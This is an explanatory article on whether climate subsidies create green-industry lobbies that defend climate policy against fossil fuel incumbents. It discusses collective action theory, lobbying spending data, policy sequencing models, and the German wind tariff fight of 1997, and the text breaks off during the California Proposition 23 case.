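# Green industries created by climate policy as a counter-lobby to fossil fuel companies

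## Why climate policy has organised opponents and few organised defenders

Climate policy covers the laws, taxes and subsidies that governments use to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Most of those emissions come from burning coal, oil and gas, so a climate policy that works shrinks the market for these fuels. Many of the companies that produce or burn them have fought such policies for decades. These companies are incumbents, meaning established firms whose assets lose value if the policy succeeds.

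Some climate policies also create winners. When a government guarantees a good price for solar power, solar companies soon form and want the guarantee to last. Some political scientists have argued that such firms can grow into a counter-lobby, an organised group that has a material stake in the policy and opposes the incumbents who want to weaken it. If they are right, the order in which a government adopts its policies matters, because an early subsidy can build support for a stricter measure later.

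### Large stakes and small ones

Climate policy has few organised defenders, even though nearly everyone gains from a stable climate, few people own oil wells or coal mines, and the majority should have the advantage in a democracy. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson challenged scholars' long-held assumption that people with a common interest would act together to further it. He argued that they may not, even if every member of the group is rational and knows exactly what is at stake.

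A lobby's success benefits every member of the group, including those who gave nothing, so each member weighs the cost of contributing against how much that contribution would increase their own gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposed rule would cost ten oil companies $1 billion, or $100 million each, and that a $20 million campaign would cut its chance of passing by 30 percentage points. A single company could pay for the whole campaign and still come out ahead, because it would save an expected $30 million even if the other nine gave nothing. Now suppose that the same rule is worth $3 billion to 300 million citizens. Each citizen's share is $10, and a $10 donation barely changes the odds. Citizens therefore have little reason to donate, even though together they stand to gain three times what the companies would lose.

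Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from lobbying to justify paying for all of it, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. Most industries contain few enough firms to be privileged or close to it. Olson noted that 153 of 421 American trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers are latent groups, which organise only when members are compelled to contribute or receive benefits that non-members cannot get.

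Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, cite an estimate that assets worth $10 trillion could lose their value in a move away from fossil fuels. They write that the fossil fuel lobby out-organises a dispersed climate movement partly because it is compact, and also because of its money, its older political connections and a body of law that grew up around high-carbon energy. The benefits of a stable climate, meanwhile, go to billions of people, many of them not yet born, and nobody can withhold them from people who did not pay.

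Environmental organisations exist, and Olson's theory is weakest at explaining them. He admitted that it was not particularly useful for philanthropic groups, whose members have motives other than their own gain. He also denied that business always wins. He thought that particular industries get their tax breaks and tariffs, but that business as a whole is a large latent group and often loses on questions that divide the nation.

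### What the lobbying records count

The best-known attempt to measure the imbalance is *The climate lobby*, by the sociologist Robert Brulle (2018). US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report regularly what they spend and on which issues. Brulle searched these reports for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade", "renewable energy" and "Keystone" (an oil pipeline) and found 64,162 that matched. For each sector and year, he calculated the share of reports that matched and counted the same share of the sector's spending as climate lobbying.

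Spending on climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016 totalled more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, the fossil fuel sector $370 million and transport $252 million. Brulle found that these three sectors and general business associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce, together outspent environmental organisations and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. Spending peaked at $362 million in 2009, as Congress considered the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national emissions. It fell after 2010, when Republicans won the House of Representatives and such a law became unlikely.

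Brulle's 10 to 1 figure is based on who spent the money, but it is easy to misread as a ratio of opponents to supporters. The lobbying reports seldom show which side the money was for. Utilities with a lot of gas-fired capacity tended to lobby for Waxman-Markey, while those with a lot of coal tended to lobby against it. Srivastav and Rafaty make a bigger mistake by attributing the whole $2 billion to the organised opposition, since Brulle's total covers everyone who lobbied on the subject, including environmental groups.

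In another respect the count is too low, because disclosure law does not cover advertising, public relations, the organising of letter-writing campaigns, or anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying. Trade associations active on climate change spent $2.2 billion on advertising and promotion between 2008 and 2018, against $729 million on lobbying, according to DeSmog's *Big Oil's Trade Group Allies Outspent Clean Energy Groups* (2023), though by no means all of that advertising concerned climate policy.

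Higher spending does not reliably win policy fights either. The House passed Waxman-Markey in 2009 even though environmental organisations and renewable energy companies spent far less on lobbying than the sectors that produce and use fossil fuels, some of whose members also wanted the bill. The bill later failed. Brulle cites a study of 98 policy issues in which the resources of the two sides had few consistent effects, while existing policy had an enormous advantage. That advantage helps incumbents when they only have to block new policy, but it should also help the defenders of a green subsidy once it is law.

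*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024; last revised May 2026) estimates how much companies listed on US stock markets spent lobbying for and against climate policy from 2001 to 2025. Firms that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 a year for it, though supporters outspent opponents in 2022. The oil and gas sector and utilities dominated the opposing side, spending roughly $262 million and $251 million over the period. Utilities also spent the most in support, ahead of carmakers and electronics firms.

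This is far more even than 10 to 1, but much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Leippold and colleagues leave out environmental organisations and unlisted companies, and their main figures leave out trade associations. They also guess each firm's position from political donations. A firm's climate lobbying counts as opposed if its executives give at least 75% of their donations to Republicans, and as supportive if they give that share to Democrats. If neither applies, the lobbyists' donations are used instead. These guesses agree on average with independent ratings of corporate lobbying, but they could be badly wrong for the firms that matter most here. A solar company whose executives give to nobody, and which hires Republican lobbyists to defend a tax credit in a Republican Congress, would count as an opponent of climate policy.

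One of their results casts doubt on the expectation that green firms will fight for climate policy. Electricity generators that relied more on coal lobbied more against climate policy, and those that relied more on nuclear power lobbied more for it. Generators that relied more on renewables lobbied for it no more or less than others.

By 2025 the renewable industry was spending substantial sums on lobbying. It spent roughly $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, compared with about $71 million from oil and gas and nearly $75 million from electric utilities, according to Inside Climate News' *The Energy Sector Has Spent Hundreds of Millions of Dollars on Lobbying* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025) reported that utilities were on track to spend $150 million over the full year, their most since 2010. These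 totals cover lobbying on every subject, so comparing them with Brulle's ratio does not show that the gap shrank from ten to one to two to one.

### How a policy can make its own supporters

Olson's logic explains why the public does not defend climate policy. Other groups still might, because governments change which groups are organised, often without meaning to.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in a 1935 book on American tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". Political scientists now call this policy feedback. Once in force, a policy affects the interests, resources and organisation of the groups that later fight over it. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the research on policy feedback into two kinds of effect. A policy can give people resources and incentives, including "spoils" that beneficiaries will mobilise to keep. It can also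 shape how people understand their situation and what they think government is for. The argument about green industry relies almost entirely on resources and incentives.

The American Farm Bureau, which both Pierson and Olson discuss, shows how a government programme can produce a powerful lobby. Farmers were the largest group in the early United States but for a long time had no lasting lobby, as Olson's theory would predict. In 1914 the Smith-Lever Act committed the federal government to share the cost of "county agents", advisers who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only where local farmers had formed an association. These associations, called Farm Bureaus, formed a national federation in 1919. It had 466,000 members by 1921 and was soon helping to push farm bills through Congress.

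The federation lost members while it was winning laws that farmers liked, and by 1933 it had 163,000. Olson attributed the decline to a backlash against a pressure group that lived on public money, which led to an agreement restricting what county agents could do for members alone. Farmers had joined for the agents' advice, since they would benefit from the laws whether or not they were members.

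Green firms are better placed to organise than farmers were. A law that creates a few large turbine manufacturers creates something close to what Olson calls a privileged group, which needs no county agent to hold it together. But policy feedback can also strengthen a law's opponents. Pierson points to the American regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once and so gave business executives a common grievance. The executives responded by founding or reviving organisations to represent business in general, including the Business Roundtable. Pierson wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how often feedback of any kind occurs. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a later study of the 2010 US health insurance law, Jacobs and Mettler stress that feedback effects do not occur everywhere and that other forces can offset them.

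### Four instruments, and who notices the bill

Whether a climate policy creates supporters or opponents depends heavily on who gains, who pays, and whether those who pay can see the cost. Four policy instruments come up often in this debate.

| Instrument | Who gains | Who pays | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feed-in tariff**: a guaranteed price per unit of renewable electricity, fixed for a number of years | Owners of solar panels and wind turbines, who may be households or farmers as well as companies; equipment makers | Usually electricity customers | Barely, while volumes are small; clearly, if the cost appears as a separate surcharge on the bill |
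| **Renewable portfolio standard**: a legal duty on electricity suppliers to obtain a set share of their power from renewable sources | Renewable generators, who get a guaranteed market but not a guaranteed price | Electricity customers, through general rates | Hardly at all, since the cost disappears into the price of power |
| **Tax credit**: a deduction from a firm's or household's tax bill for producing or investing in clean energy | Project developers, manufacturers and their investors; households that buy the equipment | Taxpayers in general, through lost revenue | Hardly at all to the individual; very clearly to legislators looking for money in a budget |
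| **Carbon price**: a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, either as a tax or through permits that firms must hold and can trade | The public; low-carbon producers, whose rivals' costs rise; whoever receives the revenue | Emitters first, then their customers | Very clearly, in the price of fuel and power |

Economists tend to favour a carbon price because it lets every firm and household find its own cheapest way of cutting emissions, but it has the worst politics of the four policies. A charge of $50 a tonne adds about 44 cents to a US gallon of petrol, which a driver sees every week, while the benefit is spread across the whole world. The other three policies concentrate the gains on identifiable firms and spread the cost thinly over customers or taxpayers. This contrast led to the idea of policy sequencing, in which governments first adopt measures with visible winners, then use those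 winners' support to pass a carbon price. Jonas Meckling and co-authors built their account of green coalitions on this idea, and the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022, later provided a very large test of it.

### The argument in four premises

Srivastav and Rafaty call the strategy "countervailance" and model a politician who chooses how ambitious climate policy should be, giving some weight to citizens and some to businesses. Among businesses, firms that gain from climate policy have bargaining power φ, a number between 0 and 1, and firms that lose have 1 − φ. If we set citizens aside, the politician makes policy more ambitious only if φ times the gain to green firms exceeds (1 − φ) times the loss to fossil firms. If fossil firms would lose three dollars for every dollar green firms gained, φ would have to be above three quarters. Subsidies help in this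 model by raising φ.

The model makes the aim clear, but it assumes that bargaining power influences decisions and leaves out how a new company gains that power. The full argument has four premises, all of them necessary.

1. **Policy creates firms.** A subsidy or mandate brings companies into existence, or draws old ones into a new business, on a scale that the market alone would not have produced.
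2. **The firms acquire a stake.** They would lose serious money if the policy went. A company that can by now compete without the subsidy, or that earns most of its profit elsewhere, may not much care.
3. **They organise.** Here Olson's logic applies to the green side as well. A few big manufacturers can be expected to pay for a lobby, but thousands of small installers have a free-rider problem of their own.
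4. **Their pressure changes decisions.** Legislators keep or strengthen a policy that they would otherwise have cut. This is the hardest premise to establish, because a policy can survive for reasons that have nothing to do with the firms that lobbied for it.

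## How a subsidy turns into a lobby

A feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for renewable power, is the clearest example of this mechanism. Suppose a solar farm would produce electricity for 20 cents a kilowatt-hour in a market where power sells for 6 cents, so nobody would build it. If the government then obliges utilities to buy solar power at 25 cents for the next 20 years, the same farm becomes a safe investment that a bank will lend against. Spain used feed-in tariffs on a large scale from 2007. The aim, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can Policy Feedback Inoculate Clean Transitions?*, was to attract investors by making renewable power more profitable.

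The investors' money pays for things with few other uses, such as solar panels, inverter factories, and installers' years of training. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Why Carbon Pricing Falls Short* calls this property "asset specificity" and uses it to explain which firms lose most from a carbon price. Oil refiners, for example, own plants that would lose much of their value. Green assets can be just as specific, so their owners have the same kind of reason to lobby.

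Companies that benefit from a subsidy do not all want the same thing. The owner of a finished solar farm with a 20-year contract loses nothing if the government closes the feed-in tariff to new projects, and may even welcome the lack of new competitors. Only a retroactive cut would hurt that owner. Developers, installers and equipment makers depend on new projects, and an end to the tariff could put many of them out of business, so they are the firms most likely to campaign for an extension.

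These firms also have everyday reasons to form a trade association. They need technical standards, someone to deal with the grid operator, and someone to read draft regulations. When the tariff comes up for renewal, the association already has staff, dues and contacts in government, so a campaign to keep the tariff costs less than it would if the firms had to organize first.

As manufacturers make more panels, they learn to make them more cheaply. Each unit of clean power then needs less support, and opponents find it harder to call the technology hopelessly expensive. The industry also spreads to firms and places that had no stake in solar power when the tariff began, which enlarges the coalition for the next policy.

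But growth can also work against the policy. If support per unit halves while volume grows fivefold, the total bill rises to two and a half times its original size. And a company that can sell solar power at the market price no longer needs the tariff, so the industry may be largest when it has the least interest in the policy that created it.

### When lobbying pays

A hypothetical subsidy illustrates when a firm with a stake in a policy will pay to defend it. The subsidy is $1 billion a year, which costs 50 million households $20 each and gives 20 firms $50 million each. It will lapse unless the legislature renews it for another year. For simplicity, the example counts the whole payment as profit, although in reality much of it would cover the extra cost of clean production.

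A firm gains from funding a campaign alone if its stake, multiplied by the change in the chance of renewal, exceeds the campaign's cost. Raising that chance by 10 percentage points is worth $5 million to each of the 20 firms, or $100 million in total. Lowering it by 10 points is worth the same total to households, but only $2 to each, so few people will spend an afternoon campaigning against renewal.

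Now suppose that the 10 points cost $20 million. The campaign is worth five times that to the industry, but no firm will pay for it alone, because each firm gains only $5 million. If the 20 firms split the bill, each pays $1 million for the same gain. Even then, each firm is tempted to drop out, which is Olson's free-rider problem within the green industry. If every $1 million buys half a percentage point, a firm's own contribution adds only $250,000 to its expected income, while the other $4.75 million of benefit goes to its 19 competitors.

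An industry in which one firm gets a large share of the subsidy has less trouble funding a campaign. If one firm received $400 million of the $1 billion, the 10 points would be worth $40 million to it, and it would pay for the whole campaign even if the others gave nothing. A longer renewal also helps. Ten years of subsidy are worth $500 million to each of the 20 equal firms, ignoring interest, so the same 10 points are worth $50 million to each, and any one of them could pay for the campaign alone.

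Now suppose that the subsidy also costs five fossil fuel companies $400 million a year each, or $2 billion in all, and that they lobby against the firms. Economists often simplify such a fight by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If each firm and company spends whatever maximises its own expected gain, the results for a one-year renewal are as follows.

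| | Green firms spend | Fossil fuel firms spend | Chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side acts as a single body | $222 million | $444 million | 33% |
| Every firm decides for itself | $5 million | $40 million | 11% |

When each side acts as one, the odds follow the total stakes, which are $1 billion for the green side and $2 billion for the fossil fuel side, so the chance of renewal is one in three. When every firm decides for itself, it considers only its own stake. Because the green side is split among more and smaller firms, a fossil fuel company's stake is eight times a green firm's, and free-riding cuts the chance of renewal to one in nine. The exact figures depend on the simplifying assumption, and the study of 98 policy issues that Brulle cites suggests that money does not lead to victories this predictably.

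Suppose one of the five incumbents, a utility, changes sides after building wind farms that gain it $400 million a year from the subsidy, which grows to $1.4 billion. The chance of renewal rises to 47% if the firms on each side act together, and to 50% if every firm decides for itself, because the utility has as much at stake as any remaining opponent and will match their spending on its own. In an industry that cannot organise, one large convert can therefore do more for a policy than all 20 of the original firms.

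### Three kinds of beneficiary

What a firm lobbies for depends on how it profits from the policy. The simplest case is a maker of a substitute for fossil fuels, such as wind turbines. It gains from both a wind subsidy and a coal tax, so it should want both. Such companies can still disagree over details. Solar panel makers may want tariffs on imported panels, while installers want cheap panels. These companies may also lobby less than their interests suggest, since Leippold and colleagues found no extra support for climate policy among generators that relied more on renewables.

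The utility that changed sides belongs to what Kupzok and Nahm (2024), in *The Decarbonization Bargain*, call the decarbonizable sector, meaning industries that have the technology to cut their emissions and could gain a competitive advantage by doing so, if they can finance the investment. Carmakers can switch to batteries, steelmakers to hydrogen or electricity, and utilities to renewables. Kupzok and Nahm leave out oil and gas producers. They doubt that carbon capture can keep the producers' existing business viable, and they regard selling green power as a different, less profitable business.

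Their theory predicts that these firms will want public money and oppose carbon penalties. A subsidy helps a carmaker pay for a battery plant, whereas a carbon price makes its existing factories more expensive to run. The government can therefore win these firms over by offering to help pay for their conversion if they accept climate targets.

Kupzok and Nahm tested this on Germany, Britain and the United States, using more than 200 documents and 17 interviews with industry representatives. In all three countries, the industries asked for large-scale support only once deep emission cuts looked hard to avoid. British steelmakers had expected to cut emissions by 40 to 50% by 2050. When the country's net-zero law raised that to at least 96%, they responded with a detailed list of requests for public support. General Motors had opposed stricter emission rules under Presidents Obama and Trump.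 After Joe Biden won the 2020 election with a large climate programme, the company promised to sell only electric vehicles by 2035 and asked for federal help. In June 2022 its chief executive joined those of Ford, Stellantis and Toyota in urging Congress to pass tax incentives.

This order of events counts against the advice to start with subsidies. These firms wanted subsidies because they expected penalties to follow. If a government offers money without a credible threat of penalties, carmakers may take it and keep making petrol cars.

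The theory also predicts that countries with a larger decarbonizable sector will spend more on climate policy. The sector produces 29% of output in Germany, where Kupzok and Nahm put annual climate spending at 1.4% of GDP. It produces 16% in both the United States and Britain, which spend about 0.5% and 0.25% respectively. Kupzok and Nahm attribute the difference between the United States and Britain partly to American federalism, which gives extra weight to Midwestern swing states with many car plants. British firms asked for much the same help and got little of it. However, three countries are too few to test the prediction, and countries with more heavy industry, such as steelworks, also have more plants to convert. Their higher spending could reflect that need as much as the industry's influence.

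A third kind of beneficiary sells a service that a rule forces other firms to buy. In the European Union's carbon market, for example, factories and power stations must have an independent verifier check their yearly emissions reports. The verifier earns its fee whether emissions rise or fall. It is therefore likely to lobby to keep the rule, extend it to more sites and require more checks, and to support licensing requirements that keep out new competitors. It has much less reason to care how high the carbon price is.

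Verifiers make cautious allies for two reasons. Their fees are small compared with the sums that a carbon price moves, so they have less to spend on politics. Their customers are also the firms that the rule constrains, some of which want it repealed. A verifier that campaigns for stricter rules may lose clients to one that keeps quiet, whereas a turbine maker can attack coal companies in public without losing sales.

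### Whether subsidies lead to carbon prices

In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (*Science*, September 2015), Meckling, Kelsey, Biber and Zysman drew on this mechanism to argue that governments should start with green industrial policy (subsidies, mandates and guaranteed prices that build low-carbon industries) and penalize polluters later. Their slogan was "carrots buy sticks". According to a university press release, *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), they preferred measures aimed at particular sectors, such as feed-in tariffs, to broad and shallow ones.

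Their main evidence was the order in which governments had acted. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* reported that, of the 54 countries and smaller jurisdictions that had adopted a carbon price before 2013, nearly two-thirds had first adopted a feed-in tariff or a renewable portfolio standard. Meckling also told E&E News, in *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, that a lack of strong local environmental policies may have contributed to the failure of ambitious programmes to cut emissions. Kelsey pointed to the failed cap-and-trade plans in Australia and at the federal level in the United States.

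The two-thirds figure means little without a comparison group. The count includes only places that adopted a carbon price, so it leaves out every place that adopted a feed-in tariff but no carbon price. If two-thirds of similar places without a carbon price also had a tariff or a portfolio standard, the figure would be no evidence that these policies lead to carbon pricing. More than a third of the 54 also adopted a carbon price without either policy. Where a tariff or standard did come first, voters who care about the climate may have pushed the government towards both that policy and carbon pricing, and the government may have passed the easier one first.

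Pahle, Flachsland and colleagues later widened the idea in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, which treats sequencing as the removal of barriers. A government first adopts a measure that deals with whatever prevents a stricter policy. Hostile industries are one obstacle, but the high cost of clean technology is another, and a subsidy can reduce that cost without creating a lobby. Their examples came from Germany and California. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) called sequencing "an influential narrative without much evidence" beyond cases like these.

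The same three economists tried to provide evidence in the working-paper version of *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), which covers 15 large emitters that had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. They sorted climate policies into eight types, including regulations, subsidies and information campaigns, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. In 12 of the 15 countries, carbon pricing tended to come last.

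They also made the comparison missing from the 2015 count. When the 15 countries adopted a carbon price, they had used an average of 29.5 of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector. Countries that had no carbon price by the end of 2020 had used an average of 19.7 by 2015, the average year of adoption. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result was less robust.

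That is better evidence for a sequence, but still weak evidence for a lobby. The difference between adopters and the rest shrank when the economists accounted for national characteristics, and they do not claim that the link is necessarily causal. They note that a government already planning a carbon price might pass other policies first to reduce its impact, in which case the planned carbon price would explain the subsidies. Five of the 15 countries also got their carbon price from a single decision, the creation of the European Union's carbon market. Above all, the score counts an information campaign just as it counts a subsidy, and the data do not record whether an industry grew, organised or lobbied.

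### Subsidising to bind a successor

A government that expects to lose office has a further reason to subsidise clean energy. It cannot stop its successor from repealing a law, but it can leave behind firms that will lobby against repeal. Aklin and Urpelainen (2013) model this reasoning formally in *Political Competition, Path Dependence, and the Strategy of Sustainable Energy Transitions*.

Aklin and Urpelainen model a "green" government, which favours renewable energy, and a "brown" one, which does not. Whoever holds power chooses how much to support renewables, knowing that the other side may take over. That support strengthens the coalition that will later argue for renewables. Outside events, such as a change in world energy prices, also affect what the next government wants to do. They find that green governments use support to create constituencies and so lock in their policies, while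 brown governments deliberately provide too little so that those constituencies do not form.

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows where both results come from. Suppose a green party would ideally spend 10 units a year on renewables and a brown party 2. Each unit spent now creates a lobby strong enough to make the next government spend an extra half unit. Each party expects to lose the next election, and its dissatisfaction, both before and after the election, grows with the square of the gap between actual spending and its ideal.

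If the green party spends 10, its brown successor will spend 7, the 2 it wants plus 5 from lobby pressure. The green party does better by spending about 11, more than it wants for its own sake, because this raises its successor's spending to about 7.6. The brown party would like to spend 2 but does best by spending nothing, because any industry it supported would push a green successor's spending even further from what the brown party wants.

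This result depends on that half unit, which falls to zero if the next government ignores the new firms. Each party then spends its own ideal amount. Aklin and Urpelainen's model also works only if the next government gives in to the constituency it inherits. They find that lock-in matters less when world energy prices are high, presumably because expensive fossil fuels give even a brown government its own reasons to support the alternatives. From a statistical analysis of actual policy, they conclude that governments do exploit this kind of lock-in for political gain.

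A brown party with strong convictions may not give way. Dumas, Rising and Urpelainen (2016), in *Political competition and renewable energy transitions over long time horizons*, extended the model to 50 years and added technological learning, so renewables become cheaper as their share of the energy supply grows. They found that a strongly committed party can force concessions from a less committed one. For instance, a moderate brown party invests a little in renewables to keep a determined green party from later launching a very expensive crash programme. But they judged that American opponents of renewables were ideologically committed themselves, which made the outlook in the United States "much less bright".

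A subsidy can also constrain the next government without creating a lobby. In the model of Behmer (2023), clean investment today crowds out polluting investment under the next brown government, as when an existing wind farm reduces the need for a new gas plant. If the two parties agree about how much damage carbon does, a carbon tax alone is best, and the green party adds subsidies only when they disagree. Biais and Landier (2025), in *Emission caps and investment in green technologies*, describe another route, in which early investment makes later investment cheaper, and a government becomes willing to cap emissions because the cap now costs less. A policy may therefore survive a change of government because of cheap technology or finished power stations rather than lobbying.

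Dodyk (2024), in *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition*, models the sequence from subsidy to carbon tax. Each legislator represents a district whose industry is either polluting or clean, and polluting districts begin with a majority. The government offers a subsidy just large enough to persuade the median legislator's district to convert, together with a low carbon tax or none. Districts that can convert more cheaply also accept. Legislators from clean districts then have a majority, and they vote for a full carbon tax because their districts share the revenue without paying the tax. If a brown party wins in the meantime, it cannot get a majority to cut the tax already in force.

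Dodyk also shows how the plan can fail. Existing clean districts will not pay for unlimited subsidies, so future carbon tax revenue has to cover the cost. If clean technology is too unproductive or conversion too expensive, no subsidy satisfies both groups. In the model, when companies think a brown party may soon take over, fewer of them invest, so the subsidy costs less and the government has more money to win over legislators. If there are enough polluting districts, a greater risk of losing power can therefore make an ambitious first step easier to pass, although it also makes the plan more likely to be interrupted.

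### What the subsidy costs

Many economists object that subsidies tend to cost more than a carbon price for each tonne of carbon avoided. A carbon price rewards each cut in proportion to the carbon saved, whereas a subsidy for wind power pays the same whether the wind farm replaces coal or much cleaner gas. The subsidy also pays for wind farms that companies would have built anyway, and gives people no reason to turn down their heating. Dodyk cites an estimate that wind and solar deployment in the six leading European countries cost society €48.3 billion in 2010.

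Subsidies also invite rent-seeking, in which firms work to win public money instead of improving their products. A government seldom knows exactly how much support an industry needs, and the industry has an incentive to exaggerate. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, list "excess rent capture and lock-in" among the dangers of the sequence that they otherwise find politically effective. The lobby that defends useful subsidies will also resist reform of wasteful ones. A brief from the Roosevelt Institute (2025) notes that some scholars, including former Biden climate officials, now want the United States to return to carbon pricing to make up for the weaknesses of the Inflation Reduction Act.

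The usual reply is that governments can rarely pass the efficient policy. A commentary published by Columbia Business School puts the appropriate carbon price at well over $200 a tonne, or almost $2 on a gallon of petrol, and few politicians could introduce that in one step and stay in office. The energy economist Mark Jaccard argues that a carbon tax makes it easier for politicians who are insincere about climate change to defeat sincere ones. He adds that flexible rules, such as renewable portfolio standards, cost less than most economists assume. Nina Kelsey, one of the four researchers behind "carrots buy sticks", said in the university's press release that a less efficient policy may lower total costs in the long run if it builds support and speeds up the process.

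Kelsey's reply works only if penalties eventually follow the subsidies. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which Meckling and Nahm co-authored, simulated the US energy system with subsidies first and penalties later. Subsidies alone did not dramatically reduce future emissions. To reach the same long-term cuts, a government that began with subsidies still needed penalties about as large as those of a government that had used them from the start. In that model, the value of subsidies therefore has to lie in making penalties easier to pass.

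The firms most useful in defending a subsidy may hinder carbon pricing. According to Kupzok and Nahm, carmakers and steelmakers will probably keep opposing carbon pricing while supporting public spending. Bringing them into the coalition makes the subsidy safer, but it also gives powerful opponents of the carbon price influence within the coalition.

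## Cases in which the new industries defended the policy

In 1997 the German government tried to cut the guaranteed price for wind power but gave up after wind firms, farmers and metalworkers campaigned against it. This is probably the clearest case of an industry defending the subsidy that built it. Firms with a stake in climate policy also took part in policy fights in California in 2010, Australia in 2014 and 2015, and Washington in 2020, but it is harder to tell how much difference they made there.

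### Germany: the price of wind power

Germany had almost no wind industry when it passed its feed-in law in 1990. Its turbines had a combined capacity of about 20 megawatts in 1989, roughly that of four large modern ones. *Three Decades of Renewable Electricity Policies in Germany* (Lauber and Mez, 2004) traces the law to conservative and Green members of parliament who wanted to create a market for renewable energy. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 had turned the public against nuclear power, and all parties voted for the bill. The big utilities hardly resisted because they expected the law to help mainly small hydropower plants and were busy taking over the East German power sector.

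The German law obliged utilities to buy renewable power at a fixed share of the average retail price, 90% for wind and solar. In 1991 that came to about 8.5 euro cents a kilowatt-hour. A separate federal programme paid the owners of some turbines up to 4 cents more. By 1995 Germany had over 1,100 megawatts of wind power, as well as turbine manufacturers, a network of local component suppliers, and farmers who owned turbines.

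Utilities had no reason to like the law because they could not claim the guaranteed price for their own turbines. The law also did not spread the cost across the country, so utilities on the windy northern coast paid most of it. In 1996 the utilities' association complained to the European Commission that the payments broke state aid rules. The Commission suggested lowering the price for wind from 90% to 75% of the retail price. The Economics Ministry, traditionally the utilities' ally in government, then proposed lower rates.

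The wind associations responded with a large demonstration, joined by the metalworkers' union, farmers' groups, churches and environmentalists. The engineering industry's association, VDMA, held a press conference in support. Wind turbines need steel towers, gearboxes and bearings, so ordinary engineering firms and their workers also had orders at stake. A Christian Democrat who was a turbine industry executive said his side worked with both the Greens and the Communists on this issue.

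Accounts differ on how the cut failed. Lauber and Mez write that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, narrowly defeated it. Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic member who led the solar campaign group Eurosolar, put the vote at eight to seven in a committee. The economics committee's report, the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft* (1997), states that the committee left support for wind unchanged to give the technology more time to develop. The bill it sent to the full chamber therefore contained no cut. The Bundestag's companion report of the same title and date covers two rival bills and records the committee's votes by party, without numbers, so Scheer's count cannot be checked against it. Most likely, the government abandoned the cut in committee and the full chamber never voted on it.

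The government had good reason to avoid that vote. Scheer thought as many as 20 Christian Democrats would have opposed the cut, and the governing coalition had won a majority of only ten seats in 1994.

The wind industry kept its price but did not get everything it wanted. The committee asked for a report by 1999 and for later proposals to deal with the problems that support for wind had caused. The new energy law added two ceilings. Once renewable power passed 5% of a local supplier's sales, the network operator above it had to cover the extra cost. Once that operator also reached 5%, and had no operator above it to pass the cost to, utilities no longer had to buy power from turbines finished after the end of that year. Some coastal areas were already close to the limit, so growth there would have stopped without another change in the law.

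The turbine market stagnated from 1996 to 1998 because the dispute left investors unsure what price they would get. After the rates survived, larger companies began building turbines and financing wind farms, which gave the lobby more money and better connections for the next dispute.

After the Social Democrats and Greens won Germany's 1998 election, their economics minister preferred a quota system, similar to a renewable portfolio standard, so the two parties' members of parliament wrote their own bill. The Bundestag held a roll-call vote on it on 25 February 2000 (*91. Sitzung*, 2000). The bill became the Renewable Energy Sources Act, which guaranteed prices for 20 years and spread the cost across the whole country. It raised the price paid for solar power from about 8 cents to 50.6 cents a kilowatt-hour.

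The metalworkers' union and VDMA, whose roughly 3,000 member firms employed about a million people, supported the bill. The main federation of German industry opposed it. The utilities were divided because PreussenElektra, which had to buy much of the coastal wind power, wanted other regions to share the cost.

Campaign groups applied most of the pressure for the new solar price. Local activists had persuaded several dozen cities, beginning with Aachen, to make their municipal utilities pay the full cost of solar power, which showed politicians that many people were willing to pay for it. Solar manufacturers, many of which failed a decade later, played a smaller part. In 1998 German factories met less than a quarter of a domestic demand of only 12 megawatts. The manufacturers' one useful threat was to move production abroad. ASE, one of the largest makers of solar cells, talked of doing so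 and then built a German factory after the government promised a support programme.

The events of 1997 are better evidence for a counter-lobby than the law of 2000. In 1997 the government wanted to cut the tariffs, and opposition within its own ranks stopped it. In 2000 a government with Green ministers might have raised the tariffs regardless of what the industry did, although the alliance helped members of parliament overrule their own economics minister.

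Public opinion is the main rival explanation for the outcome in 1997. A 1993 survey of 24 countries found that concern about global warming was highest in Germany, and the campaign included churches and environmental groups that had no financial stake in wind power. Rural conservative politicians may also have been responding to farmers' votes rather than to lobbying by turbine makers. That would still count as policy feedback, because the feed-in law had given those farmers a stake in wind power, but the feedback would have worked through votes as much as through lobbying.

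### California: the attempt to suspend the climate law

California's 2006 climate law, AB 32, required the state to cut its emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. It followed three decades of rules and subsidies for energy efficiency and renewable power. In November 2010, Californians voted on Proposition 23, which would have suspended AB 32 until unemployment had stayed at or below 5.5% for a year. Unemployment was then about 12% and had stayed that low for a year only three times since 1976, so the suspension could have lasted indefinitely.

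In *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (2013), the law professor Eric Biber, who later co-wrote the "carrots buy sticks" article, reports that supporters of the proposition raised $10.5 million, 93% of it from oil companies. Valero, a Texas refiner, gave more than $5 million. Opponents raised about $31 million. Based on Olson's logic, one would expect a few oil companies to outspend everybody who benefits from a stable climate.

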